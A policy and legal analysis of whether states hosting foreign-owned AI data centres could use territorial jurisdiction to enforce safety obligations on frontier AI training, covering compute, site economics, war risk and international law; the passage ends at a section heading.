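# Host-state jurisdiction over foreign-owned AI data centres as a basis for an AI treaty

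## Foreign-owned AI data centres and the idea of using them for a treaty

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings that holds thousands of specialised chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. Companies use these sites to create and run artificial intelligence models. American companies own, operate or are the main customers of many sites outside the United States. A state has legal authority over the persons, property and conduct on its territory, which lawyers call territorial jurisdiction. The host government can therefore make rules for a data centre even when every company involved is foreign.

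Governments already regulate foreign-owned data centres on their territory for planning, electricity and fire safety. A host-state agreement would go much further: the country where a data centre stands would impose safety obligations on anyone who trains one of the most capable AI models there. These could include testing for dangerous abilities, protecting the finished model against theft, or stopping when an authority orders it. Several countries would then commit by treaty to impose the same obligations. The treaty would not need either the United States or China to sign, unlike proposals that begin with a bargain between the two.

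### The parties to a data centre

Engineers describe the size of an AI data centre by its electrical power, because the chips use so much electricity. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented plans for a Norwegian site with 230 megawatts of power and 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work). That is 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, or about as much as an electric kettle running continuously.

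Such a site usually involves several companies. The landowner sells or leases the plot, and a builder puts up the halls and installs power and cooling. The operator runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it (computing that customers use over a network). The tenant, for example an AI developer, rents the capacity and decides what to run on the machines. A chip supplier, most often the American company Nvidia, provides the processors. One company can have more than one of these roles, and the largest cloud companies often build, own and operate their own data centres.

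A government that wants to regulate the site has to know what each of these companies can do. A landowner can end a lease but cannot see what the chips are computing. An operator can cut off a tenant and knows how many chips the tenant has rented, but may know little about the tenant's model. The tenant knows what it is training but has the least reason to tell the government.

The host state is the country where the data centre is located. The home state is the country where the company that owns, operates or rents it is based, usually the United States. A data centre has one host state but can have several home states, since its operator and tenant may be based in different countries.

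The foreign Stargate projects that OpenAI announced in 2025 included one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Norway, and both have changed a good deal since. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) sets out a plan in which the Emirati company G42 builds the site, OpenAI and the American software company Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026, but after Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf the Emirati authorities began to rethink the 5-gigawatt campus around the cluster and will probably spread the later phases over several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

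The British company Nscale was to build the Stargate Norway data centre in Narvik. A joint venture of Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would own it, and OpenAI would be one of its first customers. OpenAI never signed a contract, and in April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent the capacity instead (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI*, 2026).

### Training, inference and compute

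During training, software feeds a model large amounts of data or sets it tasks, and after each batch adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the results. This produces a file of weights. Inference is the use of that file to answer requests or carry out tasks, without changing the weights. A training run for a leading model occupies a large block of chips for weeks or months, whereas inference continues for as long as customers want it.

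The difference matters to a host state because a company can copy the weights to a data centre in another country. An authority that wants to enforce obligations on training therefore has most of its leverage while the run is still going. But the line between training and inference has blurred. Much recent training consists of letting a model attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so a training run now contains a lot of inference. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, point out in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 owe part of their progress to extra computation when answering. A rule that covered only training would miss that extra computation.

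Compute is the field's word for computing capacity, and also for the amount of calculation that someone uses. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Capacity is a rate, in FLOP per second. A training run has a total, in FLOP:

total compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

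A tenant using 100,000 chips, the number planned for Narvik, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This assumes that each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, which is about the right order of magnitude for recent hardware, and that the run achieves 40 percent of that speed. The calculation is 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6. With half the chips, the tenant would reach the same total in 180 days.

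A legal threshold in FLOP therefore applies to a training run whatever its speed. To apply one, an authority must find out how many chips a customer used for a single model and for how long, which it cannot tell from the number of chips in the building. Thresholds also become outdated as training compute grows. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute used to train frontier models doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold set at the level of today's leading models would be a quarter of the compute used for the leading models a year later.

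### Where the machines stand, who owns them and whose chips they use

A country can have a great deal of compute within its borders and still have little control over it. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply their chips.

If a Canadian company owns a data centre in Chile and fills it with American chips, all three governments have some control over it, and they may want different things. Chile can stop a training run by sending inspectors and having the electricity cut off. Canada can give the owner an order at its headquarters. The next time the owner wants to buy advanced chips, the United States can refuse the export licence that the seller needs to ship them abroad.

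Narvik is a real example of the same pattern, with a Norwegian site, a British company in charge of the project and American chips. It also shows a gap in the scheme, which leaves out the tenant. Microsoft rents the machines, and for a rule about training, the company that decides what to train matters at least as much as the company that owns the building. The management of a site can also change quickly. Nscale (2026) announced in April that it would manage the Narvik project alone, without the earlier joint venture with Aker. By July it had formed a new venture with the regional energy group Nordkraft to run the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. An order addressed to the site's manager might therefore have needed a new addressee within three months.

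Hawkins and colleagues applied their levels to nine public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe. They counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the regions had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suited to training. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries hosted AI data centres owned by their own cloud companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia.

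The Oxford census counts regions, which is a poor measure of size. It lists 27 in the European Union and 26 in the United States, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The census also leaves out private clusters that a company builds for one large tenant, where much frontier training happens.

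*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. It classifies them by operator rather than owner, recording who ran each one or sold cloud services from it. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment value, which the paper used as a proxy for compute because few projects publish their chip numbers. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment value was 56 percent. Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of the total value, and operators from the host country for 11 percent.

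The American figure may well be too low. The team could not identify the operator for 36 percent of the value, and the American share of the rest is three-quarters. However, the data cover Chinese projects poorly and end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and Stargate Norway.

Richardson and colleagues conclude from these numbers that the home state, the United States, could use American operators to regulate data centres all over the world. International law lets a state assert authority over its own nationals abroad, including companies (the nationality principle). The operators could keep records, check what AI developers say about their use of compute, and enforce rules. A host state that wants safety obligations on training would ask the same companies to do much the same work, because the machines are on its territory. Both claims to jurisdiction can be valid at once.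 Whether either government gets actual control depends, as Richardson and colleagues stress, on its power to enforce, on the company's cooperation and on existing agreements between states.

### Why middle powers look for such a lever

A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight, other than the United States or China. Examples include Britain, Japan, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Few middle powers have a company that trains frontier models, and most of the compute for such training is under American or Chinese authority. If middle powers want to influence how companies develop the most capable systems, they need a means other than their own laboratories.

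An essay by Forethought, a research organisation, argues that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in American data centres and under American jurisdiction. It advises middle powers to build up bargaining power instead of building frontier models themselves, since catching up looks very hard. One way to do this is for a government to help a frontier company build secure data centres on its soil in return for guaranteed access to the company's models. The company would also gain a stronger position in relation to its own government.

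Hosting data centres in exchange for access is different from using them to enforce a safety treaty, and the two aims conflict. A government that made such a deal risks losing its access if it threatens to halt work at the data centre. The essay says that middle powers should demand a pause or slowdown if they see the United States heading towards global dominance, and that Washington might refuse. It does not propose that host states enforce the demand through their own law.

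Hosting data centres has not ended British worries about access to AI, either. In 2026, Oxford researchers told Parliament that the United Kingdom hosts significant AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it to depend on when it matters most (University of Oxford, *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, 2026). A day later, a House of Commons committee warned that the country might not be able to rely even on allies for access to technology.

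*Programmable Sovereignty* raises probably the hardest objection to this approach. It argues that rules with no fallback capacity behind them can be disregarded when they matter most, because someone else controls the compute, the models or the chips. It proposes that states pool enough compute of their own to make their commitments credible and their dependence reversible. Hosting a foreign company's data centre costs far less, but the state then has authority over machines that it does not own and could not easily replace.

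### The proposal as a chain of claims

For host-state jurisdiction to support a treaty on frontier training, meaning the computing work that produces the most capable models of the day, five things have to be true:

1. Companies carry out a substantial share of frontier training outside their home states.
2. The host state has legal authority over that training and has not signed it away.
3. The host can detect a breach of its rules and stop it in time.
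4. The home state and the company cannot easily undo what the host has done, for instance by withholding chips or moving the work.
5. Several hosts can act together, so that a company that leaves one country meets the same rules in the next.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the whole argument is much less certain than any single claim. If each of the five claims had an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.8^5, or about one in three. This estimate is crude because most of the claims can be partly true. A host might notice a very large training run but miss a smaller one, or delay a company for months without being able to stop it permanently.

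Joint action by host states is a further condition, but it also supports the claim that nobody can easily undo a host's measures, because it makes it harder for a company to move elsewhere. It cannot stop companies from moving back to the United States, where most of the advanced clusters already stand and where no foreign host has territorial authority. How much this weakens the idea depends on how much frontier training companies need, or choose, to do abroad. The following sections test each step of the argument in turn, starting with that question.

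## Where frontier training takes place and what would move it abroad

Most of the chips that could train a frontier model are in the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, with about 10 percent in China and about 18 percent in all other countries together. The estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as a Taiwanese news report explains (何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78 percent.

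Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's compute, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project on Europe's future in AI. The project expects this share to reach 8 percent in 2028 and fall back to slightly above 5 percent by 2031. France would then have 37 percent of Europe's compute, or about 2 percent of the world total, and Norway and Germany would each have 9 percent of Europe's, or about half a percent of the world total. Countries outside Europe, the United States and China would have about 11 percent of the world total. The forecast measures compute by electrical power and assumes that companies complete most of the projects they have announced, including 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates. Even so, the share outside the United States and China would be about 16 percent, much the same as now, because American capacity would also grow.

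A frontier training run needs a very large number of suitable chips at once, usually in one place. A census of cloud regions lists a country if it has even one region with such chips, so it gives the impression that frontier training is much more widely spread than it is. The Oxford census found hardware suited to training in 24 countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), cites an Oxford count of 32 countries with the compute for advanced AI.

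### The largest sites

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates its IT power (the power for computing hardware, excluding cooling) at 1,246 megawatts. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic.

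The largest operating site abroad is probably a 473-megawatt campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, where the owner of the chips is unknown (Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*). Epoch judged that 240 megawatts were running in January 2026. The rest is a projection from satellite images taken in the spring, which showed the last four buildings almost complete.

The table compares these sites with others. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip with a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. The last column shows how long each site would take to perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP if the tenant used the whole site and achieved 40 percent of top speed. This is the total from the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 90 days. The Norwegian and Australian figures come from a copy of Epoch's data that Globaia (2026) published in September.

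| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Days for 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 6 |
| Stargate Abilene, United States | 824 | 1,019,000 | 9 |
| New Carlisle, United States | 1,037 | 818,000 | 11 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 | 584,000 | 15 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase (projected) | 200 | 253,000 | 34 |
| CoreWeave Norway | 42 | 51,000 | 171 |
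| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | 41 | 46,000 | 187 |

The Malaysian campus, in Johor Bahru, has about 40 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, so at least one site abroad is physically large enough for a very big training run. The Norwegian campus is much less suitable, because a run ten times the size of the example would take almost five years there, compared with five months in Johor Bahru.

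These are minimum times, since companies often divide a site among several users and jobs. The power figures are approximate, and Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. As of September 2026 its directory covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), so it could be missing a large foreign site. However, Epoch includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so the American lead is less likely to be a result of gaps in coverage.

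Foreign sites also have to catch up with a rising record for computing capacity at a single site, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, last updated in November 2026, reported no chips running at that site. Epoch projected 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028, based on a satellite image from November 2025. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should have more than twice as much power a few months after January 2028.

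### Whether anyone has trained a frontier model abroad

The presence of chips in a country does not show that anyone trains frontier models on them. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch's database of notable models, attributes nearly all frontier training compute to the United States and China. But Poleg assigns each model to the countries associated with it, regardless of where it was trained. If an American company trained a model in Malaysia, the dashboard would presumably count that compute as American.

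Developers seldom publish the location of a training run, so a large run abroad could go unnoticed. Epoch's entries for the four foreign sites in the table do not link any of them to the training of a particular frontier model. They list OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE, which is not yet running, and, speculatively, of the small Norwegian site. These data contain no documented case of a frontier model trained mainly outside the United States and China. Present evidence therefore does not support the first claim in the chain, that companies already do a substantial share of frontier training outside their home states.

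### Power, speed and money

The strongest reason to build abroad is to get electricity sooner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries. In the United States, such a site would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay would reduce that by about $550 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled and $338 million if the site lost typical state tax incentives.

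Delay is so expensive because a site of this size brings in almost $200 million a month at full capacity. Most other costs differ little between countries. About 80 percent of the capital goes on computing equipment, which costs much the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour can reduce only the remainder.

In the model, the estimated time from project approval to running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the land permits and planning that come before construction. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, whereas an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and local governments. Before any allowance for war, the estimated value of the UAE site is 3.5 percent higher than that of the American one.

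An extra year of delay would put the United States behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Such a delay is plausible, because new American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007, and buyers of large transformers now wait more than two years on average. Many companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, which can save a year or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that xAI's Colossus facility in Tennessee has about 460 megawatts of turbines. But on-site gas becomes difficult at the gigawatt scale, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out its turbines through 2028. Companies may therefore have the most reason to look abroad for the very large sites that suit frontier training.

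Local opposition adds to the delays. Lordstown, Ohio, where one of OpenAI's Stargate sites is under construction, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan, as Epoch AI reported. But developers who meet resistance in one state can try another before considering a site abroad.

Foreign money is a weaker reason to move frontier training abroad than it first appears. Epoch AI calculated in June that the capital spending of five large American technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which should make them more open to outside investors. But in a case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Gulf funds can also invest in data centres outside the Gulf, as Abu Dhabi's MGX has done in the Paris area for the French developer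 Mistral.

The Carnegie model is a limited guide to training. According to Carnegie, 100 megawatts is no longer frontier-training scale, and much of the information needed for the model is proprietary. Demand also matters more in the model than location. A 5 percent increase in revenue would raise the value of a site by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the Emirati advantage.

Small differences between countries make it harder for a host to impose safety rules, because a company can choose another site at little cost. A three-month delay would cost about $178 million at American figures, or half of the UAE's advantage. Rules that apply once the chips are running would probably deter investors less than an extra approval before construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also point out that a government can more easily inspect and negotiate with a company that has already sunk capital into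 the country. Yet most of that capital is in equipment, which the company could in principle ship elsewhere if it had another building with enough power.

### War and the security of model weights

The war with Iran has put the Emirati advantage in doubt. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the conflict. In July, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Missiles had struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again that month, after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard has threatened the Stargate campus in a video, though satellite images suggested construction there was continuing.

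The Carnegie team estimated what a war would do to the returns:

| Scenario for the UAE | Construction delay | Extra construction cost, excluding IT | Annual war insurance, share of capital spending | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

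Just Security also uses the short-war scenario to conclude that returns in the UAE have probably fallen below those in the United States. Two of the article's authors worked on the Carnegie model, so this is not an independent estimate.

An operator that insured a whole site at wartime prices would do much worse than in either scenario. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose to 5 percent of the insured amount after the fighting began, five times the rate in the long-war case. However, insurers were offering reduced limits, and few operators could buy enough cover for a whole site.

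Training a model abroad also creates a risk of theft, because the company has to keep the model's weights on machines within reach of a foreign government and of people it may not have vetted. The United States relaxed its controls on chip exports to the UAE in July 2026, which makes it easier to build there. But Just Security warns that the United States now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which may make it harder to protect weights against cyber theft.

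An American company might worry less about war and theft in Norway or Canada than in the Gulf. Those countries may therefore become more attractive for training if the Gulf remains dangerous, but the larger projects that started early are in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) raises the concern that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to harm their rivals. That would apply to any host with a site important enough to attack.

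### Inference near users, and training split across countries

The choice of country matters more for inference than for training. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a request to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a tenth of a second to make the round trip. A person reading a long answer would hardly notice the delay, but it is more awkward in a voice conversation, and a program that makes 300 such requests one after another loses at least 30 seconds. Some customers also need local processing because laws restrict where their data may go.

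Nobody waits for each step of a training run, so a company can train wherever it can get electricity. This makes it easier both to move training abroad and to keep it at home.

The distinction is less clear in practice because training now includes so much inference. The machines that generate the model's answers to practice problems can be in a different country from those that adjust its weights. The former need regular copies of the new weights and send back mainly text, which takes up little space. A data centre built to serve customers could do this work when demand is low. Epoch AI notes that average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, partly because of idle time. A host with only inference sites might therefore have part of a frontier training run on its territory without knowing it.

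Companies can also divide the work of adjusting the weights among sites. They usually give each site a full copy of the model and a different portion of the data. After every step, the sites exchange the weight changes they have calculated and average them. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 terabytes. If a step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 terabits, per second. A rich company could probably rent such a connection between continents, but it would be expensive, and any interruption would hold up every site.

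Researchers have developed methods that need much less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In the same example, each site would send 2 terabytes every 5,000 seconds, an average of 3.2 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial connection can carry. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient. Splitting a single copy between continents is far less practical, because the parts have to exchange data many times within each step.

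A training run across several countries is technically possible, but it would give each host only partial control. Every site would have a complete copy of the weights, which would increase the risk of theft and let the company continue training if one site closed. If sites abroad supply a share *f* of the compute and their hosts shut them down, the remaining work takes 1/(1 − *f*) times as long, provided that the other sites keep the same efficiency. The shutdown would therefore add about 5 percent to the remaining time if 5 percent of the compute were abroad, and double it if half were.

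Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI data centres to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that taking even a single-digit share of global compute offline would probably inflict real costs. That may be true of the market for computing, where a shortage affects every customer, but a single training run is easier to protect because a company can give it priority over other work. Excluding China, about a fifth of the world's AI compute is outside the United States. If a company did a fifth of a run's computing abroad and every host country halted its part, finishing the run would take about 25 percent longer, or less if the company moved other American chips onto it.

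## What international law allows a host state to require

Little frontier training seems to take place abroad so far. The argument's next claim, that the host state has legal authority over any training that does, is much easier to defend than the first. The main difficulty is that other states can also have valid powers over the same training run.

### Making, applying and enforcing rules

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert 2021) takes the definitions from the Restatement (Fourth) of US foreign relations law, a 2018 summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, as when a parliament requires safety tests before a training run. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that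 law, mainly through courts and tribunals, as when a court fines a company for skipping the tests. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply, as when an inspector has the company's electricity cut off.

The classic judgment on how far these powers extend is the Lotus case of 1927. A French steamer, the Lotus, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted one of the steamer's officers. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument by its president's casting vote. It held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed, and that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad. But it also held that a state may not enforce its laws or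 otherwise exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it.

Dodge (2018), who helped draft the Restatement's chapters on jurisdiction, explains in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* that section 432 keeps the rule that a state may enforce its law in another state's territory only with that state's consent. Norwegian officials may therefore enter the data halls in Narvik, seize equipment or disconnect the power, but American officials may do so only if Norway agrees.

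International law permits the host state to act, but domestic law must give its authorities the power to do so. A Norwegian ministry, for example, would need a Norwegian statute authorising it to halt a training run.

### Territory, nationality and effects

Under section 407 of the Restatement, a state may regulate anything to which it has a genuine connection. This is stricter than the Lotus judgment, which left states free to legislate unless a rule of international law prohibited it, but a state that regulates a data centre in its own territory passes both tests.

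States most commonly base jurisdiction on territory, which in a data centre covers the staff, the chips and the computing. H2O's *Territorial Principle*, part of an online law casebook, reproduces this rule from section 408 of the Restatement.

The second connection is nationality, on which the United States bases its claim over operators abroad. The American Law Institute's older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* also recognises it. A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, so if an American operator runs its foreign site through a local subsidiary, that subsidiary is a national of the host state. The United States would then usually have to address its orders to the American parent.

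A state can also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect on its territory. The court used an early version of this idea in the Lotus judgment when it treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory and the deaths on board as effects there. A country that suffered a serious cyberattack by a foreign AI model could make a similar claim. The claim would be harder to make while the model was still in training and had not affected anyone.

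Some links between a state and the conduct it wants to regulate are too weak to support jurisdiction. Ryngaert doubts that a foreign payment has a genuine connection to the United States merely because it is cleared in dollars through an American bank account. Similarly, a host whose machines generated a small part of a model's practice answers, while the rest of the training took place elsewhere, could regulate the machines but would have a poor claim to regulate the whole model. The older Restatement refers to conduct that takes place "wholly or in substantial part" within a state's territory, a standard that a host with half of a training run would meet much more easily than one with a fiftieth.

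### One training run and four kinds of state

Suppose an American developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days from an American operator in a middle power, and copies the finished weights to Virginia on the last day. The table shows which states could regulate what.

| State | Connection | What it may regulate | Where it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Territory | The site, its staff and the run while it takes place | At the site |
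| United States | Nationality, and territory once the weights arrive | The two companies' conduct at home and abroad | At the companies' headquarters |
| State where the developer sells the model | Territory | Sale and use of the model there | In its own market |
| State that the model harms | Effects | The conduct that causes the harm | Against people and assets within its reach |

Before and during the run, the host may require notice, testing or protection of the weights, and it may order the developer to stop. It may also prohibit the developer from sending the weights abroad until the tests are finished, because the transfer begins on the host's territory.

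Once the weights are in Virginia, the host can still punish a breach that took place in its territory and collect the fine from any assets the companies still have in the country. Its claim to regulate further training or use in Virginia is much weaker. The model originated in the host country, but no settled rule determines how long that connection supports jurisdiction, and the host has no way to enforce an order in Virginia. The host would do better to make the developer accept later obligations, such as tests before release, as a condition of using the site.

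### When two valid commands conflict

International law has no general rule that ranks these claims. The older Restatement required a state to consider whether exercising its jurisdiction was reasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 version no longer treats this as customary law because, Dodge reports, states do not in practice weigh interests case by case. Ryngaert agrees that there is too little practice to support a customary rule, but argues that general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention still impose some restraint. This dispute matters more to a state that regulates conduct abroad than to one that regulates machines on its own territory.

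Many apparent conflicts are only differences in strictness. If the host requires a safety test and the United States does not, the developer can obey both by doing the test. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hartford Fire* (1993), which Ryngaert discusses. It applied American competition law to London reinsurers already subject to British regulation, and saw no conflict between the two sets of laws.

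A real conflict arises when one state demands what the other forbids. The host's inspectors might demand technical details of a model that American law prohibits the developer from giving to foreigners. Both commands could be valid, and the developer would have to break one of them. It would presumably choose by comparing the penalties each government could impose.

The best-known example of a home state's claim is the US *CLOUD Act* (2018), which requires providers to disclose data in their possession, custody or control wherever they store it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* recounts, the Act grew out of Microsoft's refusal to comply with an American warrant for emails because it stored them in Ireland. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

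In the example, American prosecutors with a warrant could order the operator to produce files the developer had stored at the foreign site. No American official would have to go there. Dodge does not regard such an order as enforcement abroad, and notes that none of the foreign governments that filed briefs in the Microsoft case, including Ireland, described it that way. By the same reasoning, a host could order the operator's local managers to produce records kept in the United States.

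The CLOUD Act compels disclosure of data, but it gives the United States no power to keep a training run going after the host state has ordered it to stop. According to the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*, the Act's provisions apply to communication services and to companies that offer storage and processing to the public. A developer's private cluster may fall outside them. Whether an American parent controls its foreign subsidiary's data depends on the facts.

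The Act also lets a provider ask a court, normally within 14 days, to cancel or modify an order that conflicts with foreign law. This option is available only if the foreign government has a special agreement with the United States and the customer is neither American nor a US resident. The customer in the example is an American company, so the operator would have to rely instead on older case law, under which the Department of Justice expects courts to weigh the interests of both countries.

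Such an agreement would also give the host little help with its own investigations. A foreign government can use one only for serious crime and may not target American persons, a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States. The Department of Justice says that American law does not oblige a provider to comply with a foreign order, so the issuing country has to enforce the order under its own law. A host that wants the records of a training run should therefore demand them on its own territory, where it can compel compliance.

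A host with operators from several countries faces several such claims. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying* (Huynh, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia, which has both Amazon and Alibaba data centres. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad, so American and Chinese law can both reach data in Malaysia. However, having both operators also gives Malaysia an alternative if either power threatens to cut off access.

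### Why the building has no immunity

A foreign-owned data centre is subject to local law and does not have the protection that diplomatic status gives an embassy. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the host's officials may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, even though the land remains the host's territory. Foreign military bases usually operate under status-of-forces agreements, in which the host accepts limits on its jurisdiction over the visiting troops. NATO's agreement of 1951, for example, gives the sending state the first right to prosecute its soldiers for offences committed on duty.

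In both cases, the host has agreed to the exception by treaty. A private company does not gain such protection just because its home government considers its work important or because it has a military customer. If the American government itself owned the chips and used them for a public purpose, the host probably could not seize them. The Restatement's introduction, available in Japanese in *アメリカ合衆国対外関係法第4リステイトメント (1)* (2025), notes that rules on immunity restrict some acts of enforcement even on a state's own territory. A host can also give up some of its powers over private sites through digital embassies (arrangements under which foreign law governs data or computing on its territory) or investment treaties.

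### Whether a host has a duty to act

A host state might go further and argue that it must regulate dangerous training, because states have a duty to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries. This would be a better answer to an American protest than claiming only a right to regulate.

The duty originated in the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, which concerned fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and clear and convincing evidence shows the injury. It also ordered limits on the smelter's emissions, although Canada had already accepted responsibility for the damage by treaty.

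The International Court of Justice stated the principle more broadly in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters killed more than forty British sailors. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The court found from the circumstances that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing, and that Albania should have warned the ships. It refused to infer Albania's knowledge merely from its control of the territory.

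Later law turned these cases into a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts but not to guarantee the result. The fullest statement of this duty is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under the articles, states should require prior authorisation for activities that risk significant cross-border harm, and base the decision on an assessment of the risk. The articles expressly cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and many researchers describe the danger from advanced AI in those terms.

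In other respects, AI training fits these articles badly. They cover harm caused by the physical consequences of an activity, such as pollution or a burst dam, whereas the dangerous product of a training run is a file of model weights. The harm would often occur only after the developer had copied the weights elsewhere and someone had misused them, which weakens the link to the host's territory. Experts also disagree about how likely a disaster is.

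The link would be much closer if a model in training broke into foreign computers from machines in the host state. Even then, governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. A UN expert group included a similar commitment in the norms for state behaviour it agreed in 2015, but those norms are voluntary.

Because the Corfu Channel duty requires knowledge, a host that never asks what its tenants are training is less likely to know of a danger, and so less likely to breach the duty. The newer requirement to assess risks reduces this advantage, if it applies to AI at all.

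Existing law probably does not oblige hosts to stop frontier training in general. The duty gives some support to a host that demands a risk assessment, and more to one that intervenes on specific evidence of danger. If it did require states to stop training because of uncertain risks, it would apply at least as strongly to the United States, where most of the training takes place. In any case, a host's territorial jurisdiction already allows it to act without relying on the duty.

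### Rules about training and rules about sale

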